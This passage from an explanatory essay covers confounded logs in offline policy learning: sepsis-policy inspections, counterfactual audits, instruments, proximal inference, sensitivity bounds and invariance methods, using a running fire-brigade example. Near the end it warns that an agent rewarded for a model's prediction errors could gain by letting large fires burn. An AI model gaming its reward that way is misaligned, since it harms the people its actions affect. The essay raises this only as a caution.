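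Researchers with a randomized trial can compare its estimate with the one from the logged data. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (2026) points out that a gap may mean the log is confounded, the treatment works differently in the two populations, or both. For example, a randomized trial in a town of brick houses could give a different estimate from a log collected in a town of timber houses, even if the log is correctly adjusted.

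### Counting cases and inspecting simulated patients

To check overlap, developers count how often the recorded decision-makers took each action in each kind of situation. Low counts are a warning, especially for actions the learned policy prefers. These counts cannot reveal a missing confounder. Without data on fire size, for example, the town's 260 attended and 740 unattended fires seem to show ample overlap.

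In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from 20,090 intensive-care admissions and found that many of its recommendations were based on few cases. In one of its 750 patient states, most measurements were close to normal. Doctors' most common choice was 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressors, but the learned policy recommended 848 millilitres and a substantial vasopressor dose. Doctors had chosen the recommended treatment only 6 times out of 632, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 patients who received the common treatment, 148 survived. If the aggressive treatment had the same survival rate, all six patients would still survive about 60 percent of the time.

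This was not an isolated case. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where doctors had least often chosen the action the policy recommended, an average of about six times per state. In 99 of these states doctors usually gave no vasopressors, while the policy recommended them in 87. Other studies found that sepsis policies recommended too little treatment for the sickest patients. Small samples can bias a policy toward too much or too little treatment, depending on which rare action happened to be followed by good outcomes.

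The study's main purpose was to have clinicians inspect the learned model's predictions. The researchers selected cases where the policy recommended far more aggressive treatment than doctors gave, and cases where the predicted outcome was much better than the actual one. They simulated five possible courses for each patient and compared them with the medical notes.

One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. The policy recommended restarting large doses of fluids and vasopressors, and in two of the five simulations she left intensive care within four hours of receiving them. In reality, doctors would wean a patient off the drugs and watch her before letting her leave. Another patient had died of lung disease, including an advanced cancer that the model had no data on. He survived in all five simulations, although fluids and vasopressors could not have cured him.

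These cases led Ji and colleagues to a fault in the data preparation. The original code cut off each record after 20 periods and attached the patient's eventual survival or death at that point. A patient who was still receiving intensive treatment therefore appeared to leave hospital at once. Among records that ended in discharge and survival, the patient was on vasopressors in the last period in 4.9 percent of the training records and 52.8 percent of the simulated ones. The four-hour length of the periods probably contributed too, since a patient might receive the drug at the start of a period and be stable by the end.

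Inspection catches an error only if someone selects the case and finds it odd. The search for aggressive recommendations would miss a policy that wrongly withheld treatment, but the search for surprisingly good outcomes might catch it. For example, if the town's first system were a simulator, it would predict 15.1 thousand of damage from fires that had done 100 thousand with the brigade present, and anyone who read that a whole warehouse had been on fire would doubt the prediction.

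### Auditing a sepsis policy with altered measurements

In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) change a patient's measurements and check whether the recommended treatment moves in the direction that medical guidelines require. They call this test a counterfactual clinical audit.

One study compared two policies trained on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The first, a Decision Transformer, predicts each dose from the patient's measurements, the desired outcome and the previous doses. The second, HCT-RL, does not see previous doses. It also gives less weight to actions that were common in the records, and uses the penalty from Conservative Q-learning.

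| | Decision Transformer | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in predicting doctors' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Value by fitted Q-evaluation | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Change in dose when creatinine is altered at random | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Rank correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Stronger response to low blood pressure when other signs also worsen | No | Yes |

The Decision Transformer was better by both standard measures, in the first two rows. The remaining rows show the three audits.

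In the first test, the researchers added random noise only to creatinine, the kidney measurement. They regard creatinine as irrelevant to supporting a patient's circulation, so a good policy should barely react to the noise. The Decision Transformer reacted about twice as much. But doctors might reasonably consider the kidneys when giving fluids, and a policy that ignored the patient would get a perfect score on this test.

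The second audit concerned lactate, which rises when the circulation fails. Guidelines call for more support when lactate stays high. The researchers set each patient's lactate to 15 levels in turn, from very low to very high, at all six time steps the policy could see, and averaged the recommended treatment over all the test patients. HCT-RL recommended more treatment at each higher level, for a total increase of about 10 percent. The Decision Transformer's recommended treatment fell by about 15 percent at moderate to high levels, then partly recovered at the highest levels. The paper describes this as a reduction in vasopressors, but the measure combines vasopressors with fluids, so it doesn't show which of them fell.

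In the third audit, the researchers lowered blood pressure, first alone and then together with a rising heart rate and rising lactate. A patient who is deteriorating in all three ways needs more urgent help. HCT-RL raised the vasopressor dose more steeply in the combined case, while the Decision Transformer responded almost identically in both. On patients from the newer MIMIC-IV database, the Decision Transformer gave lower doses in the combined case.

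Ren and Liao attribute the lactate result to end-of-life care. When a patient is dying, doctors and family may decide to stop treatment and keep the patient comfortable, and the doctors then withdraw vasopressors. Lactate is often very high by this stage. The records contain the high lactate and the falling doses but not the decision, so a model that imitates the recorded treatment can learn that very high lactate calls for less treatment. Ren and Liao call this "toxic mimicry". The decision to stop treatment is a hidden confounder because it is unrecorded, lowers the dose and is followed by death. It is most common among patients with the worst measurements.

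This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, and without labels for the goal of care it could not show that the reversal came from patients whose treatment had been withdrawn. The researchers could retrain the model without the patients who probably had treatment withdrawn and see whether the reversal disappears. When rebuilding the AI Clinician, Ji and colleagues excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when the data ended and died within 24 hours. Such a rule misses later decisions, such as the one for the man with lung cancer, who moved to comfort care 12 days after his data ended.

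The two policies also differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered. Ren and Liao emphasise that HCT-RL, unlike the copycat policies, cannot copy previous doses. But its training also gives 21 times as much weight to imitating doses above a tiny threshold as to imitating those near zero. That alone could discourage it from withdrawing treatment.

Changing one measurement alone creates patients who may not exist. Someone whose lactate has been extremely high for a day would normally also have low blood pressure and failing organs. The lactate audit changed neither those values nor the previous doses that the Decision Transformer could see. The model might associate a day of very high lactate and little treatment with patients whose doctors had already decided to stop treatment. Its prediction of what doctors do next would then be correct, but still dangerous as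 a recommendation. The third audit partly avoids this problem because it changes three measurements together.

The lactate result also comes from a single training run, chosen for its low validation error, and the researchers did not repeat that audit on MIMIC-IV. They present the audit as a screen that a policy must pass before clinical testing, not as evidence that the policy helps patients. Guidelines give the direction in which treatment should change, but a policy can change it in that direction by the wrong amount. An audit can only alter variables that the model receives. The town's first system has no input for fire size, so an audit could not test whether a larger fire would change its advice.

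### Interpretability tools

Researchers can use interpretability tools to examine how a trained model reaches its output. They can often experiment on the model even when they can't experiment on the world, for example by covering a chest drain in an X-ray and checking whether the risk score falls. One of the 2026 robot studies went further and blocked routes inside the network.

Such experiments show what causes the model's output, not what causes the outcome. Applied to the town's first system, a perfect tool would show that a call raises predicted damage by 55.6 thousand. This correctly describes the model, but only someone who knows about fires can tell that it is a bad guide to action. It also matters whether a tool detects that a network contains a cue or that it uses the cue, since a network can contain a cue it no longer uses, as the robot policies did after task scrubbing.

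### Automated causal discovery and tests for hidden confounders

Causal discovery programs try to infer the causal diagram from data. Many look for pairs of variables that become unrelated when others are held constant, and remove the arrow between them. In a realistic fire log that records size, where damage varies among similar fires, no two of size, call and damage would become unrelated. Such a program would keep all three arrows, and every ordering of the variables would fit the data equally well, so someone has to specify that size comes first.

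These methods also usually assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are unrelated only when the diagram implies it, not because two influences happen to cancel. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) gives the extreme case of a dataset in which no variable is related to any other, which any causal structure could have produced unless one adds an assumption such as faithfulness.

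Cancellation is a real possibility when people respond well to danger. If the brigade were so effective that attended large fires did 19.6 thousand of damage instead of 100 thousand, attended and unattended fires would both average 15.1 thousand. A program comparing these averages would find no connection between calling and damage, even though the brigade was preventing 180 thousand of damage at every large fire it attended. Faithfulness also failed in the MountainCar recordings, where a statistical search would have ruled out the true causes.

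Other methods test for hidden confounders without drawing the whole causal diagram. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) uses data from several hospitals, schools or studies. The test assumes that what drives treatment and what drives outcomes vary independently from place to place, so if the two vary together, that suggests a hidden confounder.

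The fire figures show how this could work. Consider two towns whose residents have the same calling habits, but where 10 percent of fires are large in the first and 40 percent in the second. Residents call for 18 percent of all fires in the first town and 42 percent in the second, while unattended fires average 12.3 thousand in the first and 23.1 thousand in the second. The town that calls more has worse unattended fires, which would be surprising if nothing hidden affected both. But the test would not detect the hidden factor if every town had the same mix of fires, and it could give a false positive if towns with frequent calls had more flammable buildings for an unrelated reason.

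*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) presents a test that needs only one dataset, if the relations in it are nonlinear. It outperformed earlier methods on synthetic data and on a standard dataset about twins. The two models of the town show that no such test can work on every log, so any such test has to assume something about the form of the relations that rules out one of the models in advance.

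Causal foundation models, a newer approach, estimate causal effects automatically. In *Causal Foundation Models*, Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) describe them as neural networks trained on many simulated datasets with known causes. Given a new dataset, such a network estimates the effect of a treatment without further training. Stith and colleagues report that these models are faster and more accurate than traditional methods.

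The approach still depends on assumptions about the data. Stith and colleagues describe a standard set that includes overlap and ignorability, meaning no unmeasured confounding. The third assumption is that one case's treatment does not affect another case and that the treatment has no hidden versions. The first part could fail in a town with only two engines, and the second could fail if a brigade sometimes sends two firefighters and sometimes five.

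If the log includes fire sizes, a network that relies on these assumptions should estimate that calling the brigade saves about 24 thousand per fire. If the log omits them, assuming ignorability means treating the crude difference as the effect of calling, so even a perfect network of this kind would estimate that the brigade adds 55.6 thousand.

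## Correcting the estimate and the policy

How a developer can correct for a misleading log depends mostly on whether the log records the confounder. If it does, reweighting the records is enough. Otherwise, the developer needs another source of evidence, such as an accident that changed what people did, rough measurements of the missing variable, or an experiment.

### When the log records fire size

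The adjustment formula from the first section averages damage within each fire size. Inverse probability weighting gets the same answer by weighting each record by 1 / P(a | s), where P(a | s) is the probability that residents take the recorded action a at a fire of size s. Residents call the brigade to 10 percent of small fires, so each attended small fire stands in for ten small fires. The estimate for always calling is

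(80 × 5 / 0.1 + 180 × 100 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 24 thousand

These are the weights of importance sampling, which gave 48 thousand for never calling in the section on learned policies.

Either method is easy with two fire sizes. In a hospital log with 40 columns, few patients match on all of them, so it can be easier to fit a model of how doctors choose treatments and use its probabilities to weight the patients.

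The estimate for never calling is fragile because each of the 20 unattended large fires has a weight of 10 and adds 2 thousand to the estimate. If chance had left 15 such fires, the estimate would be 38 thousand, and with 25 it would be 58 thousand. Using the frequencies in the log as the probabilities removes the error from this chance variation, since 15 fires would then get a weight of 200/15 each, but the estimate still depends on individual fires. If one of the 20 were a warehouse fire that did a million in damage, the estimate would rise from 48 to 56 thousand. The same fire among the attended large fires would change the estimate for always calling by less than 1 thousand.

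Analysts often cap the weights to limit this problem, but the cap biases the estimate. A cap of 5 would lower the estimate for never calling to 28 thousand.

Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a model m(a, s) that predicts damage from the action and the size. For n fires, the estimate for action a is

(1/n) Σᵢ [ m(a, sᵢ) + 1(aᵢ = a) / P(a | sᵢ) × (yᵢ − m(a, sᵢ)) ]

where yᵢ is the recorded damage and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if residents took action a at fire i and 0 otherwise. The estimate starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors.

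Suppose the model correctly predicts 10 thousand for unattended small fires but predicts 150 thousand for unattended large ones, which is too low. Its predictions average 38 thousand. The 20 unattended large fires each exceed their prediction by 50 thousand, and with weights of 10 they add 20 × 50 × 10 / 1,000 = 10 thousand, which brings the estimate to 48 thousand. If the model is right and the probabilities are wrong, the errors average zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate fails if both are wrong. It also fails if the log omits fire size, because then neither the model nor the probabilities can depend on it, and the estimate is 15.1 thousand again.

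### A station that happens to be busy

An instrument is a variable that changes the action for reasons unrelated to the danger. Suppose residents phone about the next thousand fires as they always have, but the town's only engine happens to be out at a road accident during half of them. The log doesn't record fire sizes. It shows that the brigade attended 26 percent of fires when the engine was free, with average damage of 29.6 thousand, and none when the engine was out, with average damage of 48 thousand. The effect per attended fire is the difference in damage divided by the difference in attendance:

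(48 − 29.6) / 0.26 ≈ 70.8 thousand saved

The figure equals the average damage at attended fires only because the brigade halves damage in this example. It is larger than the 24 thousand difference between always calling and never calling because it covers only the fires that residents report, most of which are large.

The method needs four assumptions. The instrument must affect attendance, which anyone can check in the log. It must be unrelated to the hidden confounder. If the engine tends to be out in dry, windy weather, when 30 percent of fires are large instead of 20 percent, average damage in busy periods is 67 thousand and the estimate roughly doubles to 144 thousand. The instrument must also affect damage only through attendance, which would be false if residents fought the fire themselves on hearing that nobody was coming. A busy engine must never cause the brigade to attend a fire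 it would otherwise have skipped.

Even a good instrument may not settle which policy is best. The busy periods directly show the harm from never calling an engine, but they don't show the effect of always calling one, because a busy engine makes no difference at fires that nobody reports. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem, which is that a yes-or-no instrument typically identifies the effect only for the cases whose treatment it changes, and nobody can pick out those cases in advance in a new population.

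Response times also provide evidence about real fires, since they depend partly on distance and traffic. *Effect of fire department response time on fire damage in the Netherlands* (2025) used records of building fires from 2018 to 2022. VU Amsterdam's *Research confirms* (2025) reports that, across 15,576 fires, the likelihood of severe damage or total loss rose by about 1.2 percent with each extra minute, and faster after ten minutes. This supports the view that the brigade helps, but it is weaker evidence than a good instrument would provide, because the buildings that wait longest may be remote farms that burn differently from town houses.

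Harris, Singer and colleagues (2018), in *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care*, studied 12,380 patients whose condition had worsened on ordinary wards in 48 British hospitals. Of those admitted to critical care within four hours, 36.7 percent died within 90 days, compared with 28.6 percent of the others. Adjusting for recorded severity made the two groups' survival about equal, which removed the apparent harm of prompt admission without showing a benefit.

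The researchers then used the number of empty beds as an instrument. Units with at least two empty beds admitted 21 percent of patients promptly, compared with 9 percent for full units. Patients were equally ill on average in both cases, as an instrument requires. Mortality was 30.0 percent when beds were free and 31.6 percent when the unit was full. In the full analysis, prompt admission lowered mortality by an estimated 7.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). For the 4,560 patients whom the assessor had recommended for critical care, the estimated reduction was 16.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 31.3.

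The interval is wide because empty beds changed the treatment of relatively few patients. When units were full, patients were also less likely to be admitted at any time in the following week (25 percent against 38), so the estimate may partly reflect the benefit of being admitted at all. *Benefits of ICU admission in critically ill patients* studied 8,201 patients using a different instrument, the specialty of the doctor deciding on admission, and found no significant effect on deaths.

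### Two rough measurements of a hidden cause

Sometimes a log lacks the confounder but contains variables related to it. Suppose a smoke sensor on the town hall goes off for 90 percent of large fires and 10 percent of small ones, before anyone has time to call. Adjusting for the sensor as if it were fire size removes only some of the confounding, because among fires with the same sensor reading, the attended ones are still more often large. The adjusted estimates are 42.6 thousand for always calling and 20.3 thousand for never calling, which still make not calling look better.

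Proximal causal inference corrects for this by using two such variables, or proxies. The second proxy here is whether a passer-by posted a photo of the smoke before anyone called, which happens at 80 percent of large fires and 20 percent of small ones. The log would show:

| | Fires | Share that set off the sensor | Mean damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not attended, photo | 160 | 18.0% | 29.0 |
| Not attended, no photo | 580 | 10.6% | 11.3 |
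| Attended, photo | 160 | 82.0% | 90.5 |
| Attended, no photo | 100 | 38.8% | 39.2 |

The calculation takes three steps.

1. Among unattended fires, compare those with and without a photo. Damage rises by about 2.375 thousand for each percentage point in the share that set off the sensor.
2. Find the share for all 1,000 fires, which is 26 percent, or 8 points above the unattended fires with a photo.
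3. Extend the line to that share: 29.0 + 8 × 2.375 = 48 thousand.

For attended fires the slope is 1.1875 thousand per point, and a sensor share of 26 percent is 56 points below that of the group with a photo, so the estimate is 90.5 − 56 × 1.1875 = 24 thousand. Both answers are right, even though nobody recorded the size of any fire. The method works because the sensor share rises linearly with the share of large fires, so extending the line to 26 percent gives the estimate for the town's true mix of large and small fires.

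*Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) gives the main requirements for the two proxies. One proxy, here the photo, must not affect the outcome, and the action must not affect the other, here the sensor. *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference* (2024) adds that both must be associated with the hidden confounder. It also notes that epidemiologists have long used such variables, called negative controls, to detect confounding, but have only recently begun using them to remove it.

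The proxies must also be unrelated to each other among fires of the same size, as *A regression-based approach for bidirectional proximal causal inference* (2025) sets out. A small heap of burning tyres could break this rule, because its thick smoke would set off the sensor and attract photographers. The proxies also need enough distinct values. Two yes-or-no proxies can stand in for a hidden variable that has two levels, but not for one that has three.

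Analysts must use their own knowledge to decide which variables qualify. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) says they must correctly sort variables into ordinary confounders, action-side proxies and outcome-side proxies. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) argues that this requirement is still more realistic than the usual assumption, since recorded variables are at best proxies for the real reasons behind people's decisions.

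Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato (2018) applied a related idea to reinforcement learning in *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings*. They trained a neural network to infer a hidden confounder from sequences of observations, actions and rewards, assuming the confounder stays fixed within each sequence. The learning program then averaged rewards over the confounder's overall distribution, as the adjustment formula does. Their method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated tasks modified to include a confounder. But they concede that nobody knows in practice whether real data meet the assumptions behind proxy methods, and that their kind of network isn't guaranteed to find the true model even when those assumptions hold.

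### Bounding the answer

Without an instrument or proxies, an analyst can still ask which answers are possible if the confounding is not too strong. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how far a hidden variable u can change the odds of an action. If x is what the log records, the model assumes that

1/Γ ≤ odds(a | x, u) / odds(a | x) ≤ Γ

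where the odds of an action are its probability divided by one minus that probability. When Γ is 1 there is no hidden confounding. Like the E-value, Γ describes the strength of a possible confounder, but it limits only the confounder's link with the action.

In a log that doesn't record fire size, the overall odds of a call are 0.26/0.74 ≈ 0.35. The odds for large fires are 0.9/0.1 = 9, about 25.6 times the overall odds, and the odds for small fires are about a third of the overall odds. An analyst therefore needs a Γ of at least 25.6 to allow for the true odds at both sizes.

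Each value of Γ limits the weight that a record can have. If w is the ordinary inverse probability weight, the true weight lies between 1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(w − 1). For an unattended fire, w is 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35, so with Γ = 25.6 the true weight lies between 1.01 and 10. The largest and smallest averages that such weights allow, when they add up to 1,000 fires, are the bounds. If each fire does exactly the average damage of its cell, the results in thousands are:

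| Γ | Always calling | Never calling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 31.8 to 88.1 | 14.1 to 20.5 |
| 25.6 | 24.0 to 91.6 | 13.9 to 48.0 |

With Γ = 25.6, always calling could save 24 thousand per fire compared with never calling, or cost 77.7 thousand more. These bounds contain the truth but don't show whether the brigade helps. With Γ = 5, the bounds are misleading. The ranges for always calling and never calling don't overlap, so an analyst would conclude with some confidence that calling causes damage. The ranges overlap only when Γ reaches about 9.9.

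The town does know the cost of one policy, which is to leave the decision to the residents. They can see how large a fire is, and their habits cost 29.6 thousand per fire. A cautious town would prefer this to a policy that might cost 48 or 91.6 thousand. Jin and colleagues include a similar option in an extension of their method. They suggest it when the bounds are too wide to justify compulsory treatment, because people's own choices may reflect information that the log lacks.

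### Policies that must not do worse than a baseline

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, used these limits to train policies. Their method starts with a baseline policy π₀, such as current medical practice, and looks for the policy π that solves

minimise over π: the maximum, over all weights W that Γ allows, of R(π, π₀; W)

Here R is the estimated harm from using π instead of π₀. The baseline scores zero under any weights, so the method chooses another policy only if that policy is estimated to be better even under the least favourable weights. Kallus and Zhou prove that, if the true weights lie within the limits, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow.

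The value of the guarantee depends on the baseline. If the town gives its current practice as never calling, a method with Γ = 25.6 keeps that policy, because at that Γ any amount of calling might do harm. If the town gives its current practice as always calling, the method keeps that instead.

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on hormone therapy for women after menopause, a well-known case of misleading records. In the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, women on the therapy had 40 to 50 percent less coronary heart disease. In the parallel randomized trial, researchers stopped the hormone treatment early because heart disease had increased. One possible explanation is that women who chose the therapy were more health-conscious.

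Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure minus an artificial bonus for treatment, and the bonus represented the treatment's other benefits. They varied the bonus to see how the methods behaved.

- When treatment was bad for nearly everyone, standard methods did harm and the robust policy treated almost nobody.
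- At intermediate values, standard methods still did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policy did better for some values of Γ.
- When treatment was good for nearly everyone, the robust policy treated too few women and did worse than ordinary weighting.

To choose Γ, Kallus and Zhou suggest dropping each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, dropping any variable other than age changed the odds by a factor between about 0.8 and 1.2. This method is sensible only if the hidden confounder resembles the recorded variables. A town that recorded the day of the week and the street name but not the size of the fire would also find small changes, and might choose a Γ far below 25.6.

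In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) found that Kallus and Zhou's policy quickly falls back to the baseline as Γ grows. They derived the tightest bounds the model allows and a less noisy way to estimate them. The table shows how much each method improved on random treatment in their simulations, where they set Γ to the true strength of the confounding.

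| True strength of confounding (Γ) | Ordinary weighting | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Caution hurts slightly when confounding is weak and helps a lot when confounding is moderate. At a strength of 16, every method gains little, and the last figure is uncertain (±0.22).

Jin and colleagues applied similar bounds to Head Start, an American preschool programme for children from low-income families. They used records of 3,826 children and measured the outcome with a vocabulary test. A standard method that assumes no hidden confounding assigned no children to Head Start. Families and administrators choose who enrols, partly for reasons the records don't contain, so the programme may look worse than it is. When the researchers set Γ to 3.6, their method assigned Head Start to a disadvantaged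 group and no preschool to most of the others. This assignment fits the programme's purpose better, but the researchers had no trial to check whether the children would learn more under it.

In their other example, which used records of 9,223 applicants for job training, the standard method recommended training nearly everyone. The researchers compared it with two policies that allow for confounding. The first had to improve on no training even in the worst case, and it trained almost nobody once Γ reached 1.5. The second was less cautious. It maximised worst-case earnings and trained under 5 percent of applicants at Γ = 2.5. The researchers' own calibration suggested a Γ of 2.5 for the first policy and 4.5 for the second, and at those values neither gives much guidance about whom to train.

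### Experiments

Randomizing the action makes it independent of all hidden variables, which is why the hormone trial could overturn the observational results. Kallus and Zhou mention another randomized trial, at eBay, which showed that observational studies had credited search ads with sales they hadn't caused. Many of the people who saw the ads were already loyal customers or intended to buy.

Randomization prevents confounding only when the groups are compared as assigned. The job-training records came from a trial that randomized eligibility, but about 23 percent of people didn't follow their assignment. Comparing those who trained with those who didn't would bring the confounding back, because more motivated people may have been more likely to turn up. Assignment can instead be used as an instrument for training to estimate its effect.

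A town that can't justify leaving large fires to burn could still randomize safely by sending the brigade to a random sample of the fires that a sensor detects but nobody reports. These fires average 15.1 thousand in damage without help and would average half that with it. They make up 74 percent of all fires, so sending the brigade to every one would lower the overall average from 29.6 to 24 thousand, the true cost of always calling. The town already learned the cost of never calling from the fires that burned while the engine was busy, so it could learn both costs without deliberately withholding help from anyone.

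Another option is to randomize only where experts see little difference between the actions. In a town that always calls, staying away from 40 small fires would cost 200 thousand, compared with 4 million for 40 large ones. But the town would learn nothing about large fires, where the decision matters most. Someone also has to judge which options are nearly equal without relying on the confounded log.

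A learning agent can also choose its own experiments. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes an iterative method that rewards agents for finding errors in a causal model. In a small grid world, agents had to eat food to stay healthy and could collect keys to open chests. On two of the three maps, an agent usually had a key by the time it ate, so the model wrongly learned that keys improve health.

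1. Collect data, at first with random actions.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts each variable from the variables one step earlier.
3. Train an agent on a reward for challenging the model.
4. Add the agent's experience to the data and refit the model.

The researchers compared three rewards. The first tests a single causal link. If the model includes a causal link from keys to higher health, the agent gets more reward for having many keys and low health. The second rewards the agent for setting one variable to a chosen value while keeping the rest much the same. The third rewards the agent for the model's prediction errors. In this world, the informative experiment is to use up the key on a chest and then eat.

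Random actions and agents trained on the game's ordinary reward almost never led to the right model on the two misleading maps. Agents trained to challenge the model led to the right one more often, and rewarding prediction errors worked best. The other two rewards depended on picking the right link or variable to test and stopped working well as the number of variables grew.

The approach is safe in a grid world but might not be elsewhere. The town's first system predicts 15.1 thousand in damage for an unattended fire, but a large one would do 200 thousand. An agent rewarded for that system's errors could therefore earn the most by letting large fires burn. The researchers judged success by whether the model was right, not by what happened to the agent along the way.

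### Data from several cities

Data from several places can help if their residents respond to danger differently. Suppose a second town has the same mix of fires, but its residents decide whether to call the brigade by tossing a coin. Damage there averages 24 thousand for attended fires and 48 thousand for unattended ones, the reverse of the pattern in the first town. For a fire of a given size, the damage with the brigade is the same in both towns, and so is the damage without it.

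Invariant prediction uses this difference. It tests every subset S of the recorded variables and accepts those for which P(y | x_S) is the same in every environment, meaning every town or hospital in the data. It keeps the variables that appear in all the accepted subsets. In the fire example, it rejects the call alone and fire size alone, because the average damage given either one depends on local habits. It accepts the two together, which gives the right estimates. If neither town recorded fire size, it would accept nothing, so the analyst would at least know that something is missing.

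Testing subsets is impractical for images or text, where no single pixel or word is a meaningful cause. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, learns the features instead. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes its two parts, a feature extractor Φ and a classifier w that makes predictions from the features. If Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, the objective is

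minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment

A feature such as "brigade called" should then drop out, because the best way to use it differs between the two towns. This objective is hard to optimise, since checking the condition means solving a separate problem for each environment. Most researchers use an approximation called IRMv1, which fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

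minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1

The gradient for an environment is zero if rescaling the predictions couldn't reduce the error there. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes the penalty as a measure of how far the fixed classifier is from the best linear one for each environment. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy.

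*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit by relying on spurious features. One reason is that a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly in every environment, which makes the gradient in the penalty close to zero whatever features the network uses. The paper proposes also applying the penalty to artificially extended distributions, and reports better results on small simulated systems and on larger networks.

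*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from mixed sources, cites a case study of invariant risk minimization (IRM) on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM improved little on ordinary training because the features it was supposed to learn instead of the spurious ones were complex. Its performance also depended on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation was. The library's documentation describes later versions of IRM that limit how much information the features can carry as potentially more effective.

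Even with perfect optimisation, invariance methods would have a more basic problem. They remove associations that change from place to place, but people everywhere call for help when a fire is large. If all cities have the same habits and the same mix of fires, and none records fire size, attended fires average 70.8 thousand and unattended ones 15.1 thousand in every city. The methods keep this spurious association because it is the same everywhere.

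Differences between cities don't necessarily help. The two towns in the previous section had the same calling habits but different shares of large fires. Damage from attended fires averages 52.5 thousand in one and 86.4 thousand in the other, about four times the average for unattended fires in each. A strict test would detect the difference between the towns, but a method that tolerates some variation could treat the link between calling and greater damage as a stable pattern, because it appears in both. The coin-tossing town was useful because its residents' calls did not depend on the danger. Adding more cities that send extra crews to large fires could not replace it, however many there were.

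### Deleting suspect inputs

The easiest remedy is to delete any input that looks misleading and retrain. This was the right choice for the siren, because it didn't exist when the policy had to decide. In other cases the model may recover the same information from the remaining columns, as it could with asthma, or lose information it needed.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when each value of the feature occurs equally often with each outcome. Removing it can also make a model depend more on other spurious features. They derived these results for linear models with more parameters than training examples, and found the same effects in nonlinear models trained to detect toxic comments and to classify photographs of faces.

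Deleting one input can shift a model's reliance onto both useful and misleading inputs. When many sets of weights fit the training data, training tends to settle on small ones. Suppose a linear model has one training record, in which fire size, siren and day of the week are all coded as 1 and the damage is 3. The smallest weights that fit are 1, 1 and 1. If a developer deletes the siren, the remaining weights become 1.5 and 1.5. This usefully increases the model's reliance on fire size, but it also increases its unwanted reliance on the day of the week by the same amount.

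Khani and Liang suggest robust self-training, in which the full model labels unlabelled examples and a second model, without the spurious feature, learns from those labels and the original data. This removed the feature without lowering overall accuracy. However, it would not make a confounded prediction safe to act on, because the second model learns to reproduce the full model's predictions. If the full model had learned from the town's log that fires do less damage when nobody calls, the second model would learn the same thing.

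## Whether language models avoid the error

A language model asked why fires with more firefighters do more damage will usually answer that large fires cause both. That shows recall, since the explanation is common in the text such models learn from. The town's first system instead had to infer from a table what calling the brigade does, and its advice then determined what people did. A language model could explain the fallacy correctly and still commit it on a table with unfamiliar column names. It could also infer the right effect and then act badly, so recall, inference from data and action need separate tests.

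### The argument that scaling is not enough

According to an argument that circulated among AI safety researchers in 2022, larger models and more text will not remove the error. Developers train language models mainly by minimising the average prediction error on a fixed collection of text, and a correlation that improves the predictions lowers this average whether or not it is causal.

More varied data may not help, because the strength of a spurious correlation can differ from place to place. In the two towns from the section on detection, 10 and 40 percent of fires are large. Suppose a model learns from a thousand fires in each town, with no record of each fire's size or town. It predicts 76.3 thousand of damage for attended fires, which is wrong in both towns, and 16.8 thousand for unattended ones, so it would still advise against calling. Training the model further while it is in use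 might correct this, or might only replace the old spurious correlations with new ones.

One reply is that text, unlike a log, describes experiments and their results. People also learn most of their science from books. A model that reads about the controlled burns in the first section can learn that larger crews get water onto a fire sooner. This reply holds when the model only has to recall what it has read, but not when it is given a new log about something nobody has written about.

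Another reply is that models can reason explicitly. A model could write out a causal diagram, identify fire size as a missing variable and request it. People also need explicit methods for this, and they took centuries to develop them.

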